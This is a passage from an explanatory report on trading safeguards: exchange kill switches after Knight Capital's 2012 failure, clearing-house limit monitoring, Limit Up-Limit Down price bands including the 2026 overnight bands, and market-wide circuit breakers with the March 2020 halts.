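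David Lauer, the former high-frequency trader who also spoke at the roundtable, disagreed, arguing that people cannot monitor systems this complex and that computers should monitor computers (WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*). Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel wanted exchanges to be able to stop a firm and each firm to have its own manual switch. He suggested that exchanges provide a separate connection or web page for firms to cancel their open orders quickly, which would help a firm whose own trading system had frozen.

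In remarks that Citadel (2013) later quoted to the CFTC, Nazarali also blamed the first five minutes of the Knight incident on a software problem and the next 35 on Knight's failure to manage its risk and shut the software off. This seems broadly right, and it weakens Steinberg's argument. NYSE and Knight had several conversations of the kind he wanted, and the orders kept coming. A conversation may still be the right first step, but the exchange needs to cut the firm off if the call doesn't quickly settle the matter.

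There was less agreement about what should trigger the switch. NYSE had signed the working group's letter, which proposed a limit on net exposure, but its speaker at the roundtable described a limit based on trading volume (Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*). SEC chair Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better than a complicated one. Panellists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several thresholds and time for the firm to explain itself before the switch was triggered.

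Schapiro also objected when someone called the choice to stop processing orders a commercial decision for each firm, because she thought it concerned the integrity of the whole market. If she was right, firms should not decide on their own whether they have a limit.

### What the exchanges built

Direct Edge and BATS, then separate exchange operators, introduced their tools in November 2012. After Nasdaq's three-hour outage in August 2013, Schapiro's successor, Mary Jo White, called on the heads of the exchanges to introduce kill switches (Markets Media's *Kill Switches Stir Controversy* (2013)). NYSE introduced its tools in December 2013 and Nasdaq in March 2014.

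NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of NYSE, said in its own filing that speakers at the roundtable had generally supported a switch that would let an exchange end a firm's trading if it threatened the integrity of the market (SEC). But NYSE Arca was instead offering firms a set of tools to monitor and address their own risk.

Nasdaq described its switch, which was free and optional, in a filing that the SEC (2014) published. A firm could set an exposure limit for each of its identifiers and change it during the day. Nasdaq sent an e-mail when the value of the firm's trades reached 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. If the firm passed the limit, Nasdaq blocked new orders under that identifier and cancelled the open ones.

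Before trading again, the firm had to explain to Nasdaq's staff what had triggered the switch and why it was safe to resume. The working group's plan was less strict and required only a spoken confirmation.

The switch also could not apply a separate limit to each trading desk if a firm's desks shared one identifier, so a fault at one would stop them all. It would not cancel auction orders at times when Nasdaq's rules prevented firms from cancelling them, such as the last two minutes before the market opened and the last ten before it closed.

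Citadel (2014) welcomed Nasdaq's switch but told the SEC that optional tools were not enough, because a firm careless enough to release untested software might also be careless about setting a limit. Citadel wanted the SEC to require exchanges to run their own switches, with clear authority and responsibility to block trading that appeared erroneous. By its own figures, Citadel accounted for more than 13% of trading in US-listed shares, so it had a lot to lose from other firms' errors.

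According to Citadel, Knight's trading went on for more than 30 minutes after NYSE spotted it because NYSE had no kill switch. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that NYSE eventually decided to shut Knight off, so perhaps NYSE could disconnect a member but had no agreed point at which to do it. In that case, clear authority would have mattered more than new software, because an exchange that cuts off a healthy member by mistake can expect complaints and perhaps a lawsuit.

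NYSE and Cboe, which had bought BATS, rebuilt their tools in April 2020, and Nasdaq did the same in August. Together the three groups ran about a dozen of the 17 US stock exchanges, according to *Market Structure Risk Controls*, a 2021 report from NSCC's parent company, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC).

The newer tools count open orders as well as completed trades. When a firm exceeds a limit, the exchange cancels its open orders and rejects new ones until someone resets the limit. The firm sets the limit by default but can hand control to its clearing firm, the broker that settles its trades. If both set a limit, the lower one applies. The clearing firm has a stronger reason to set a cautious limit, since it could be left with the trading firm's losses and earns none of the trading profit.

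The tools were still optional in 2021. DTCC, which would like them to be mandatory, wrote that until 2020 few firms and exchanges had been able to develop kill switches. Several exchanges had already offered them for years, so DTCC may have meant that few firms used them.

Exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect. GETCO (2012), the trading firm that later merged with Knight, pointed out that the Market Access Rule did not require firms to use this feature, and that firms could use it only where an exchange provided it. GETCO wanted regulators to encourage its use.

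Cancel-on-disconnect is most useful when a firm's system crashes and leaves old orders behind. Suppose a market maker has open orders to buy 300 stocks when its network fails. If the market falls, other firms will sell to it at its old prices, and it can't withdraw the orders. With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange cancels them when it detects the break. The feature would not have stopped Knight's router by itself, because the router stayed connected, but it would have made disconnecting the router safer.

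### What EU venues must be able to do

EU law does not leave this to the venues. Article 18 of RTS 7, which appears in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires every trading venue to limit the number of orders each member can send per second, to have pre-trade checks and to be able to suspend a member or one of its traders. It can do so on its own initiative or at the request of:

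- the member itself
- the clearing member that settles its trades
- the clearing house, if its governing rules allow this
- the regulator

This list gives several people outside the firm a way to stop it. A clearing member that sees a customer's losses growing can ask the venue to stop the customer's trading without waiting for the customer to respond. The working group's plan did not provide for this, although it suggested that clearing firms might be able to use the limits.

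Venues must also have a kill functionality that cancels a member's open orders when the member asks because a technical fault prevents it from cancelling them itself, when the orders are mistaken duplicates, or when the venue or the regulator has suspended the member. Read literally, the last case does not cover a suspension that a clearing member requested, though a venue could probably treat that suspension as its own decision.

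As with a firm's own kill switch, cancelling open orders does not stop new ones, so the venue has to suspend the firm to stop a runaway router.

Article 18 does not specify how large a position or loss should lead to a suspension. Venues must publish their policies on suspending members and cancelling orders, so a firm can find out in advance how its venue will act, but they don't have to publish the exact number of orders a member may send per second.

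The table compares these arrangements.

| | 2012 proposal | Nasdaq in 2014 | US exchange groups from 2020 | RTS 7, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, for all member brokers | No | No | Yes, venues must have the power |
| Who sets the limit? | Firm and exchange | Firm | Firm, or its clearing firm | No exposure limit in the article |
| What does it count? | Trades | Trades | Trades and open orders | Not applicable |
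| New orders | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked by suspension |
| Open orders | Not specified | Cancelled, except some auction orders | Cancelled | Cancelled in three situations |
| Restart | Spoken confirmation | Firm explains the cause and why it is safe | Exchanges expected to use a named approver | Left to the venue's policy |

### The blind spot between exchanges

Each exchange counts only the trades that happen on it. Suppose a firm trades on four exchanges, A to D, and sets a limit of $10 million at each. The next table shows the firm's net position in one stock, in millions of dollars, on a normal day and on a day when its router is faulty.

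| | A | B | C | D | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty day | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 | +36 |

On the normal day the firm buys shares on A and sells them on B, as market makers ordinarily do. It ends with no position, but A and B each see a position of $8 million and send alerts. On the faulty day the firm owns $36 million of the stock, but no exchange has stopped it because each sees only $9 million.

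If the firm divided a single $10 million limit among the four exchanges, A and B would cut the firm off on the normal day. A firm that trades on many exchanges therefore needs high limits, which let a fault grow larger before any exchange reacts.

Even if A cuts the firm off, the firm's router can keep sending orders to B, C and D. The working group suggested that an exchange could send the others a confidential notice when it halted a firm, but said the idea needed more work because not every firm belongs to every exchange. Each exchange would also still decide whether to act on the notice. The Register (2012) noted the same weakness in the existing switches, which each market could choose whether to use.

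Exchange limits also do not cover trades on alternative trading systems, of which there were more than 40 by 2021, or orders that brokers fill themselves. The working group focused on exchanges because the Market Access Rule already required these other venues to have similar controls. But those controls also cover only part of a firm's trading.

### What the clearing house sees

NSCC has the widest view of a firm's trading. In 2020 it cleared $1.7 trillion a day in trades between brokers. It can add up the firm's trades on A, B, C and D and see the $36 million position if it receives them in time. Late reporting often prevented this in 2012, and speakers at the roundtable agreed that firms should have to report in real time.

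In 2014 NSCC introduced Limit Monitoring, a tool that all its members must use. Members can see their own trading, and that of the smaller firms whose trades they clear, against preset limits. DTCC says the tool provides information in close to real time and gives early warning of unusual or unintended trading.

Limit Monitoring would have solved part of Knight's problem, because staff could have checked the firm's total trading against limits without relying on PMON, Knight's own monitoring screen.

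But it only warns the firm and does not block its next order at any exchange. Someone at the firm has to read the warning, believe it and switch off the right system. Staff at Knight could already see the position growing and did not stop the router. Better information would have helped a firm like that only if someone there had known they were allowed to act on it.

NSCC could not easily stop the faulty firm after the warning by refusing to clear its trades, because that would move the risk to firms that had done nothing wrong. A pension fund's broker, for example, cannot choose its buyer when it sells shares on an exchange. If the buyer were the faulty firm and NSCC refused the trade, the broker would lose NSCC's guarantee, and the buyer might fail before paying.

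DTCC suggested several ways to connect the trades NSCC sees with the trades venues can stop. For off-exchange trades, brokers often have standing agreements that let one broker submit trades to NSCC for both. These agreements have usually named only the clearing brokers. DTCC proposed adding the client's identifier and a dollar limit. NSCC's system would hold any trade that went over the limit, retry it during the day in case the parties had raised the limit, and reject it if it was still over at the end of the day.

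This would protect a clearing broker from unlimited losses on a client's trades, a concern raised by a Bank of America executive whom DTCC quoted. Because it would act after the trade, DTCC also wanted alternative trading systems to check orders against the same limits during matching, which would prevent trades that exceeded them.

DTCC proposed combining a firm's exchange limits across the exchange groups. The next step might be a "Credit Hub" that holds the limits for the whole market. In the example with four exchanges, a hub with a single limit of $10 million could let the firm trade on the normal day and stop it everywhere on the faulty day.

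A hub would have to collect every trade and send the result back to each exchange, and a fast, faulty system would keep trading in the meantime. A mistake at the hub could also cut a healthy firm off from the whole market at once, a larger version of what TD Ameritrade feared in 2012. Setting a high limit at the hub and keeping a faster one at each exchange would reduce both problems.

DTCC's three main recommendations in 2021 were limits on peak net notional exposure at each exchange, better real-time detection of abnormal trading, and a study of a combined control at the clearing house. DTCC presented these as ideas for discussion, and some might need regulatory approval. The Industry Working Group had made the same three recommendations, in almost the same words, in September 2012.

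## Price bands that pause a single stock

Price bands set a highest and a lowest price for each stock, and no venue may trade the stock outside them, whoever sends the order. An exchange can therefore apply them without knowing how much a firm has traded, which it must know to limit that firm.

The system is formally called Limit Up-Limit Down. The US exchanges and FINRA run it under a joint plan, and the SEC must approve changes to it. When the bands began on 8 April 2013, they covered only the larger stocks for part of the trading day. Since 5 August 2013 they have applied to nearly all listed US shares throughout regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reprints the plan's current text.

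### The reference price and the percentages

The operator of the public price feed calculates the bands. It averages the prices of the trades in a stock over the preceding five minutes, on all venues, to get the reference price. It then applies a percentage, p:

- lower band = reference price × (1 − p)
- upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded products (funds and notes that trade like shares) with more than $2 million of trading a day. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

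| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the band percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily move of an index, have bands wider by the same multiple. A fund that aims for three times its index and trades above $3 has a 30% band.

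The feed's operator recalculates the average continuously but moves the bands only when the average is at least 1% away from the current reference price. Each new reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds. Without these two rules, the bands would change with almost every trade.

The average gives every trade the same weight, whether it is for 100 shares or 10,000. A faulty program that sends many small orders, as Knight's did, can therefore move the reference price towards the prices of its own trades more than it could if trades were weighted by size.

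Because there are no earlier trades to average at the start of the day, the first reference price is normally the opening price on the stock's primary listing exchange. For the next five minutes, the average covers only trades since the opening. If the exchange opens a stock with quotes and no trade, the previous day's close serves as the opening price. This may explain some of the pauses in 84 stocks after NYSE skipped its opening auctions in January 2023, because a stock with overnight news could have started the day far from its previous close.

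### A $40 stock from normal trading to reopening

Suppose a stock in the S&P 500 closed at $40 yesterday and has traded at about $40 all morning. Its reference price is $40.00, and its bands are $38.00 and $42.00.

Just before 11:00 a.m., a faulty program starts selling. When the five-minute average falls to $39.70, 0.75% below the reference price, the bands don't change. At 11:03:00 the average reaches $39.60, exactly 1% below the reference price, and the feed sends out new bands of $37.62 and $41.58.

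The selling speeds up, and at 11:03:20 the lowest price any seller is offering falls to $37.62, the lower band. This puts the stock in a limit state. The feed flags the offer and stops updating the bands. Trading can continue, but not below $37.62.

The limit state lasts at most 15 seconds. If sellers are offering 50,000 shares at $37.62, the stock leaves the limit state when buyers take all 50,000 or the sellers withdraw the rest. The feed then calculates new bands from the last five minutes of trades, and trading does not pause.

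Suppose buyers take only 30,000. At 11:03:35 the primary listing exchange must declare a trading pause. The pause appears on the feed, and nobody may trade the stock anywhere, although venues may still display bids and offers. At 11:08:35 the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction. It accepts a price only within limits called auction collars, and it can extend the auction if the orders do not match within them.

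If the auction produces a price of $38.20, that becomes the new reference price, the bands move to $36.29 and $40.11, and trading resumes on every venue.

Combining a limit with a pause handles both mistaken and justified price falls. If a faulty program or a mistyped order pushes the price down, 15 seconds may be enough for buyers to absorb the shares, and the price never goes below the band. If the company has announced terrible results, its shares may really be worth $30, and a fixed floor would stop people from trading at that price. The auction lets the price move outside the old bands after traders have had five minutes to think.

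The same steps apply in reverse when buyers push a stock up to its upper band.

Under the plan, a stock can enter a straddle state without reaching a limit state. In the example, this happens if the best bid falls to $37.00 while the lowest offer stays at $38.50. The bid is outside the bands, so nobody may trade against it, but no seller has lowered an offer to the band. The listing exchange may, but need not, declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

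If a stock is paused in the last ten minutes of regular hours, the exchange holds the closing auction instead of reopening the stock.

### How every venue stops at once

Each venue compares its own trades with the bands from the feed, and no central system blocks the orders. The plan requires each exchange to adopt a rule that makes its members comply. Every venue, including private venues and brokers that fill orders in-house, must have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades outside the bands.

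Price bands cover the whole market, whereas an exposure limit at a single exchange misses activity on other exchanges. The reference price uses trades from the whole market, and every venue applies the same bands. When the listing exchange declares a pause, a router can't avoid it by sending orders to another exchange, because the stock is paused there too.

The arrangement depends on the feed and the listing exchange, so the plan covers a failure of either. If the feed has not yet sent bands but a reference price is available, a venue may calculate them itself. If technical trouble prevents the listing exchange from reopening a stock, the exchange tells the feed's operator, who issues new bands no earlier than ten minutes after the pause began. The new bands use the band the stock had reached as their reference price, with triple the normal percentages for the first 30 seconds. In the example,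 they would run from $31.98 to $43.26.

Opening, reopening and closing auctions on the listing exchange are exempt from the bands. Without the exemption, a price could never move more than 5% at once, but the exemption also lets a bad auction price through.

The 2010 single-stock breakers were triggered only after a trade had reached the threshold, whereas a price band blocks the mistaken trade. In the example, a stray order to sell 100 shares at $30 would trade with any buyers at $37.62 or higher, and trading would continue.

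### The morning of 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a period of falling prices in the US and abroad. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares or bonds. Mary Jo White, then SEC chair, told the agency's investor committee that the bands had paused trading in many of these products and that some appeared to have traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* counted more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products.

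SEC staff analysed the day in *Equity Market Volatility*, an 88-page research note published that December. The note gave the staff's findings, not the commissioners' views, and proposed no new rules. It identified market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, as one of the causes because they added to an excess of selling and pushed prices down further. The National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) also pointed to the lack of a uniform approach among the exchanges.

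A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell the shares it holds. They do less of this when they are unsure what the holdings are worth. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses that day came from a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of the traders who usually supply bids and offers. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be paused, perhaps because investors use them to sell the whole market quickly. Funds whose shares traded often relative to the number outstanding were less likely to be paused.

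Once a price is wrong, the bands can slow its recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40, but a rush of market orders in a thin market leaves it trading at $32 for several minutes. With a 5% band, it can trade only between $30.40 and $33.60. An investor willing to pay $38 can't buy above $33.60, so bids accumulate at the upper band. If there are too few sellers at that price, the exchange pauses the fund for five minutes. If it reopens at $36, the upper band is $37.80, and the fund may soon pause again. It can take two pauses and more than ten minutes to reach a price that buyers would have paid immediately.

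This criticism of the design is fair, but it does not show that the market would have done better without the bands. The bands stopped sellers from pushing a fund much further down, and the pauses gave buyers time to arrive. The design served investors badly when a fund reopened at another poor price, because the new bands then formed around that price.

NYSE later abolished Rule 48, which had let it skip some opening steps on volatile days. In January 2017 the SEC approved the Twelfth Amendment to the plan, which changed how stocks reopen after a pause. Pauses had sometimes kept a stock from recovering after a sharp fall, according to Markets Media's report on the change. Under the amendment, a pause lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the stock, and no other venue may resume trading without new bands. Previously, other venues could resume after ten minutes even if the listing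 exchange had not reopened the stock. The exchanges also changed their own auction rules. One commenter quoted in the SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* expected the changes to produce more accurate reopening prices and fewer repeated pauses.

The plan was still a pilot at that time. The SEC made it permanent in April 2019 with its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), after finding that the bands had dealt effectively with extraordinary volatility. Studies by the exchanges and by the SEC's own economists had concluded that the bands dampened price swings. The exchanges run the system, so they had an interest in that conclusion that the SEC's economists did not share.

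### Losses that leave prices alone

Price bands respond only to the price of one stock over a few minutes, so a firm can lose a great deal of money without moving any price far enough to trigger one. The program in the earlier example, which kept buying a stock and selling it a cent lower, would never come near a band.

A program can also build up a huge position by spreading its orders across many stocks. Suppose it buys $20 million of each of 100 large stocks and pushes each price up by 3%. Every stock stays inside its 5% band, so none is paused. The firm now holds $2 billion of shares and has paid about 1.5% too much for them on average. When prices return to where they started, it loses about $30 million, plus whatever it costs to sell.

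The bands also move with the market, so a stock can move a long way without triggering a pause if it moves slowly enough. Suppose a program pushes the $40 stock down steadily by 40 cents a minute. The five-minute average is then about $1.00 above the latest price. The rule about 1% moves can leave the reference price another 40 cents or so higher, so the latest price is at most about $1.40 below the reference price. The lower band is more than $1.80 below the reference price, so the stock can fall 10%, to $36, in ten minutes without entering a limit state.

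Tighter bands would catch more of these faults but would also pause healthy stocks on ordinary busy days. After Knight's failure, the Industry Working Group reviewed the bands, which had not yet taken effect, and saw no obvious need to change them. It asked only that full coverage begin sooner, and focused mainly on limits on firms. That seems the right priority, since a stock's price is a poor measure of whether one firm is in trouble.

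### Regulation NMS and the new night sessions

The plan operates under Regulation NMS, the SEC's main set of rules for share trading across venues, which the agency is reviewing. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, October 2026) reported that proposed changes could come in early 2027. Whether they will affect the bands won't be clear until the SEC publishes them. They could affect the bands indirectly, because the plan exempts some trades by referring to Rule 611, the part of the regulation about trading at the best price. If the SEC rewrote that rule, the exchanges might have to rewrite the exemption.

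A more immediate change is overnight trading on exchanges. Four alternative trading systems, including Blue Ocean, already trade US shares at night. According to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), SEC staff found that these hours account for about 0.9% of trading volume, but that the figure had grown by 359% in a year. The SEC has conditionally approved night sessions at Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. As of 3 December 2026, these were still due to begin on 6 December, according to Walia's *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (2026).

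The ordinary bands apply only during regular hours, so the exchanges proposed temporary bands for night trading. The SEC received no comments and approved the proposal on 5 August 2026 (*Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). When the members of the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan filed the proposal, they wrote that the exchanges could start night trading without the new bands, though they expected both to begin on the same day.

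Each stock's night bands are based on its official closing price and its last sale of a normal-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If the $40 stock closes at $40 and rises to $44 by 7:45, its night bands are $32.00 and $52.80. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives the cutoff as 7:30, the time Blue Ocean uses for its own bands.

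These bands stay fixed from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Venues must block trades outside them, but reaching a band does not start a limit state or an automatic pause. The listing exchange may halt the stock if it thinks a halt is necessary, and the stock stays halted for the rest of the night session. The exchanges decided against automatic pauses because they expected too few orders at night for a reopening auction to work well.

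The overnight bands give much weaker protection against a faulty program. During the day, the program selling the $40 stock can't push the price below $38.00, and 15 seconds at that floor can lead to a pause. At night, if the last sale before the bands are set is also $40, the program can push the price down to $32.00. It can then keep selling there for hours, as long as there are buyers and nobody at the listing exchange decides to step in. Prices are also easier to move at night because fewer people are trading.

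The night bands are even weaker for low-priced stocks. The plan sets each band at least $3 from the reference price for stocks that close at $1 or more, and at least $1 away for those that close lower. For any stock under $15, that minimum is more than 20% of the price. A $5 stock can trade anywhere from $2 to $8, and a $2 stock has no lower limit because $3 below its reference price is less than zero. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, a reasonable concern for a stock at 50 cents but much less so for one at $10.

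Using Blue Ocean's data, the exchanges estimated that on an average day the bands would affect none of the S&P 500 stocks and about one other security. Blue Ocean already rejects orders outside its own 20% limits, so the exchanges could only count trades that came close, treating a move of 18% as a sign that orders would have reached the band. The average is also a poor guide to a night when a large program fails or bad news arrives from abroad, which is when the bands would matter.

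As an added protection, Nasdaq accepts only limit orders at night, according to Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). Traders must therefore set the worst price they will accept and cannot use market orders, which did so much harm in August 2015.

The next table shows what the plan covers once the night sessions begin.

| Eastern Time | Session | Price bands under the plan |
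|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | Pre-market | None |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | Regular hours | Moving bands with automatic pauses |
| 4:00 p.m. to 8:00 p.m. | After hours | None |
| 8:00 p.m. to 9:00 p.m. | Closed | Not needed |
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | Overnight | Fixed 20% bands, pauses only at the listing exchange's choice |

On a full trading day the plan therefore covers 13.5 of the 23 hours. The exchanges left out the pre-market session because companies often publish results then, and they did not want bands based on the previous day to hold back the price response. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025) reports a poll in which 74% of the exchange's member brokers who replied wanted the bands extended to all open hours. MEMX wanted more study of the details and doubted whether halts would help alongside bands that stay fixed.

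The exchanges plan to replace the temporary bands by the end of 2027, after studying how night trading develops. They expect the new bands to move during the night, as the daytime bands do, and perhaps to be narrower for some stocks. The feed's operators would calculate the new bands in place of the listing exchanges.

The temporary rules let a listing exchange halt a single stock overnight, but they contain no market-wide halt if hundreds of stocks fall together.

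## Market-wide circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls by a set percentage in a day. It operates only during regular trading hours. In May 2026, Clancy reported in *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* that circuit breakers for the night sessions were still an open question.

The exchanges created the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those drops initially equalled 12% and 19% of the index, but share prices rose so much that by July 1996 the same drops equalled only 4.5% and 7%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated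 Approval* (2022).

The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but these were still too low. On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m., when it was down 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points, and at 3:30 the second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also found little sign that the market was running out of buyers, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and FINRA with advice from trading firms. In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with percentage triggers.

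### What changed in 2012

The 1998 rules were still in force during the flash crash of May 2010 and on the day of Knight's failure. The table compares them with their replacements, using the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012).

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow Jones Industrial Average | S&P 500 |
| Triggers | Falls of 10%, 20% and 30% | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% |
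| How often the levels change | Every quarter | Every day |
| Level 1 halt | One hour before 2:00 p.m., 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30, none after that | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m., none after that |
| Level 2 halt | Two hours before 1:00 p.m., one hour from 1:00 to 2:00, rest of the day after that | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m., none after that |
| Level 3 halt | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

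The old percentages were only approximate. At the start of each quarter, the exchanges took 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow's average close in the previous month, rounded each to the nearest 50 points and used those figures for three months. If the Dow averaged 10,000 in March, for example, Level 1 was a fall of 1,000 points until the end of June. That was a fall of only 8.3% if the Dow had since climbed to 12,000, and 12.5% if it had dropped to 8,000. The new rules calculate the percentages from the previous day's close.

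The exchanges chose the S&P 500 because it covers many more companies than the Dow. It also underlies the most heavily traded stock-index futures, which makes it easier to halt stock and futures trading together. The exchanges shortened the halts because they thought 15 minutes was long enough for traders to reassess in an automated market.

The old breakers did not halt trading on 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow was down about 9%, just short of the Level 1 threshold. It was down a little over 300 points at 2:42 p.m. and almost 1,000 five minutes later, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. Level 1 halts did not apply from 2:30 p.m. onwards, so trading would have continued even if the Dow had fallen 15%.

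Under the new rules, a 9% fall at that hour would have halted the market for 15 minutes. Prices rebounded so fast that the halt might have lasted longer than the worst of the crash. But it could have prevented some of the trades at a penny in the minority of shares that fell much further than the market as a whole.

### A fall through all three levels

Suppose the S&P 500 closes at 6,000 on Monday. Tuesday's levels are:

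- Level 1: 6,000 × 0.93 = 5,580
- Level 2: 6,000 × 0.87 = 5,220
- Level 3: 6,000 × 0.80 = 4,800

At 10:20 a.m. on Tuesday the index falls to 5,580, and trading stops until 10:35. The index recovers to 5,700 and falls to 5,580 again at 11:30, but trading continues because Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. At 1:10 p.m. the index reaches 5,220, and trading stops until 1:25. At 2:50 it reaches 4,800, and the market closes for the day. If 4,800 is also the closing value, Wednesday's levels are 4,464, 4,176 and 3,840.

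The breaker is weakest in the last 35 minutes of trading. If the index is still at 5,700 at 3:25 p.m., it can fall almost to 4,800 by 4:00 without a halt. Several commenters on the 2012 proposal objected to this, including the futures exchange CME and CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton. CME and two industry groups wanted a 13% fall after 3:25 to end trading for the day. The exchanges replied that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the normal close, and they promised to keep studying the question. Their reply is a better argument against a short halt than against CME's proposal to end the session.

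### From the index to the halt

No official has to decide to stop the market. Software detects the fall and passes the instruction on in these steps:

1. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the index, calculates its value separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London. The exchange group Cboe distributes the values.
2. An operator of the public price feeds works out the day's three levels before the market opens. From 9:30 a.m. it compares them with a new index value every second.
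3. When the index reaches a level, the operator's software sends a breach message to everyone who receives the feeds.
4. Each stock's primary listing exchange sends a halt message for that stock, and all venues stop trading it.
5. After a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, the listing exchange sends a message to resume and reopens the stock with an auction. The other venues wait for new price bands, which in practice means waiting for the auction to finish.

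Options exchanges' rules require them to halt when the share market does. Many exchanges still let firms cancel orders during a halt. In March 2020, for example, Cboe told customers that three of its exchanges would accept cancellations throughout the halt and queue new orders for the reopening. A firm with a faulty program could therefore cancel its orders during a halt, but it could not sell its unwanted shares.

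The S&P 500 index is a more reliable trigger than the price of any one product. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed SPY, the largest fund that tracks the index, from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden fall could trigger a breaker based on SPY's price. Moving the index as far would take a burst of orders in a large share of the 500 companies at once.

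The drawback is that the whole market depends on one company's calculation, which the MWCB Working Group called a single point of failure despite the three data centres. The group recommended a second calculation by an independent organisation, and S&P Dow Jones Indices said it intended to arrange one.

### The four halts of March 2020

The new breakers first acted in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each halt was at Level 1.

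| Date | Halt began | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed the published levels for 12 March as 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, which correspond to a previous close of about 2,741.38.

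The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had finished their opening auctions. The index could still fall that fast, probably because S&P Dow Jones Indices had begun to use prices from all exchanges after the disorderly opening of 24 August 2015. Later on 16 March, the index started to fall again in the last 35 minutes of trading and finished down 12%, about one percentage point short of Level 2. Reaching Level 2 that late in the day would not have halted trading.

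More than 9,000 shares and about 900,000 options series halted in each of the four halts. The share markets stopped promptly, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had begun, nearly all of them on Nasdaq's options exchanges. Nasdaq later changed its systems to remove the delay.

After each of the rule's 15-minute halts, S&P 500 stocks took up to 15 more minutes to resume trading and all other shares took up to 30, so some investors waited up to 45 minutes in total.

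The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. The SEC agreed they had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Prices normally swing most just after the opening and settle during the morning, so they might have settled anyway on the three days with early halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, was more confident in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, though its members operate the circuit breakers.

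### Halting the futures market

Futures on the S&P 500 trade at CME, under the CFTC's supervision. If they kept trading normally during a halt in shares, selling would move to the futures market. CME did not receive the share market's feeds, so in March 2020 its staff learned of each halt on a conference call that NYSE had opened as the index neared a 7% fall. They then stopped the futures by hand, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays, and CME let the trades stand.

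A limit on overnight futures trading caused a different problem. At that time the futures could not trade more than 5% below their previous settlement price, and they reached that floor before the halts on 9, 12 and 16 March. On each of those mornings, from when the futures reached the floor until 9:30, traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares were likely to open 6% or 12% lower.

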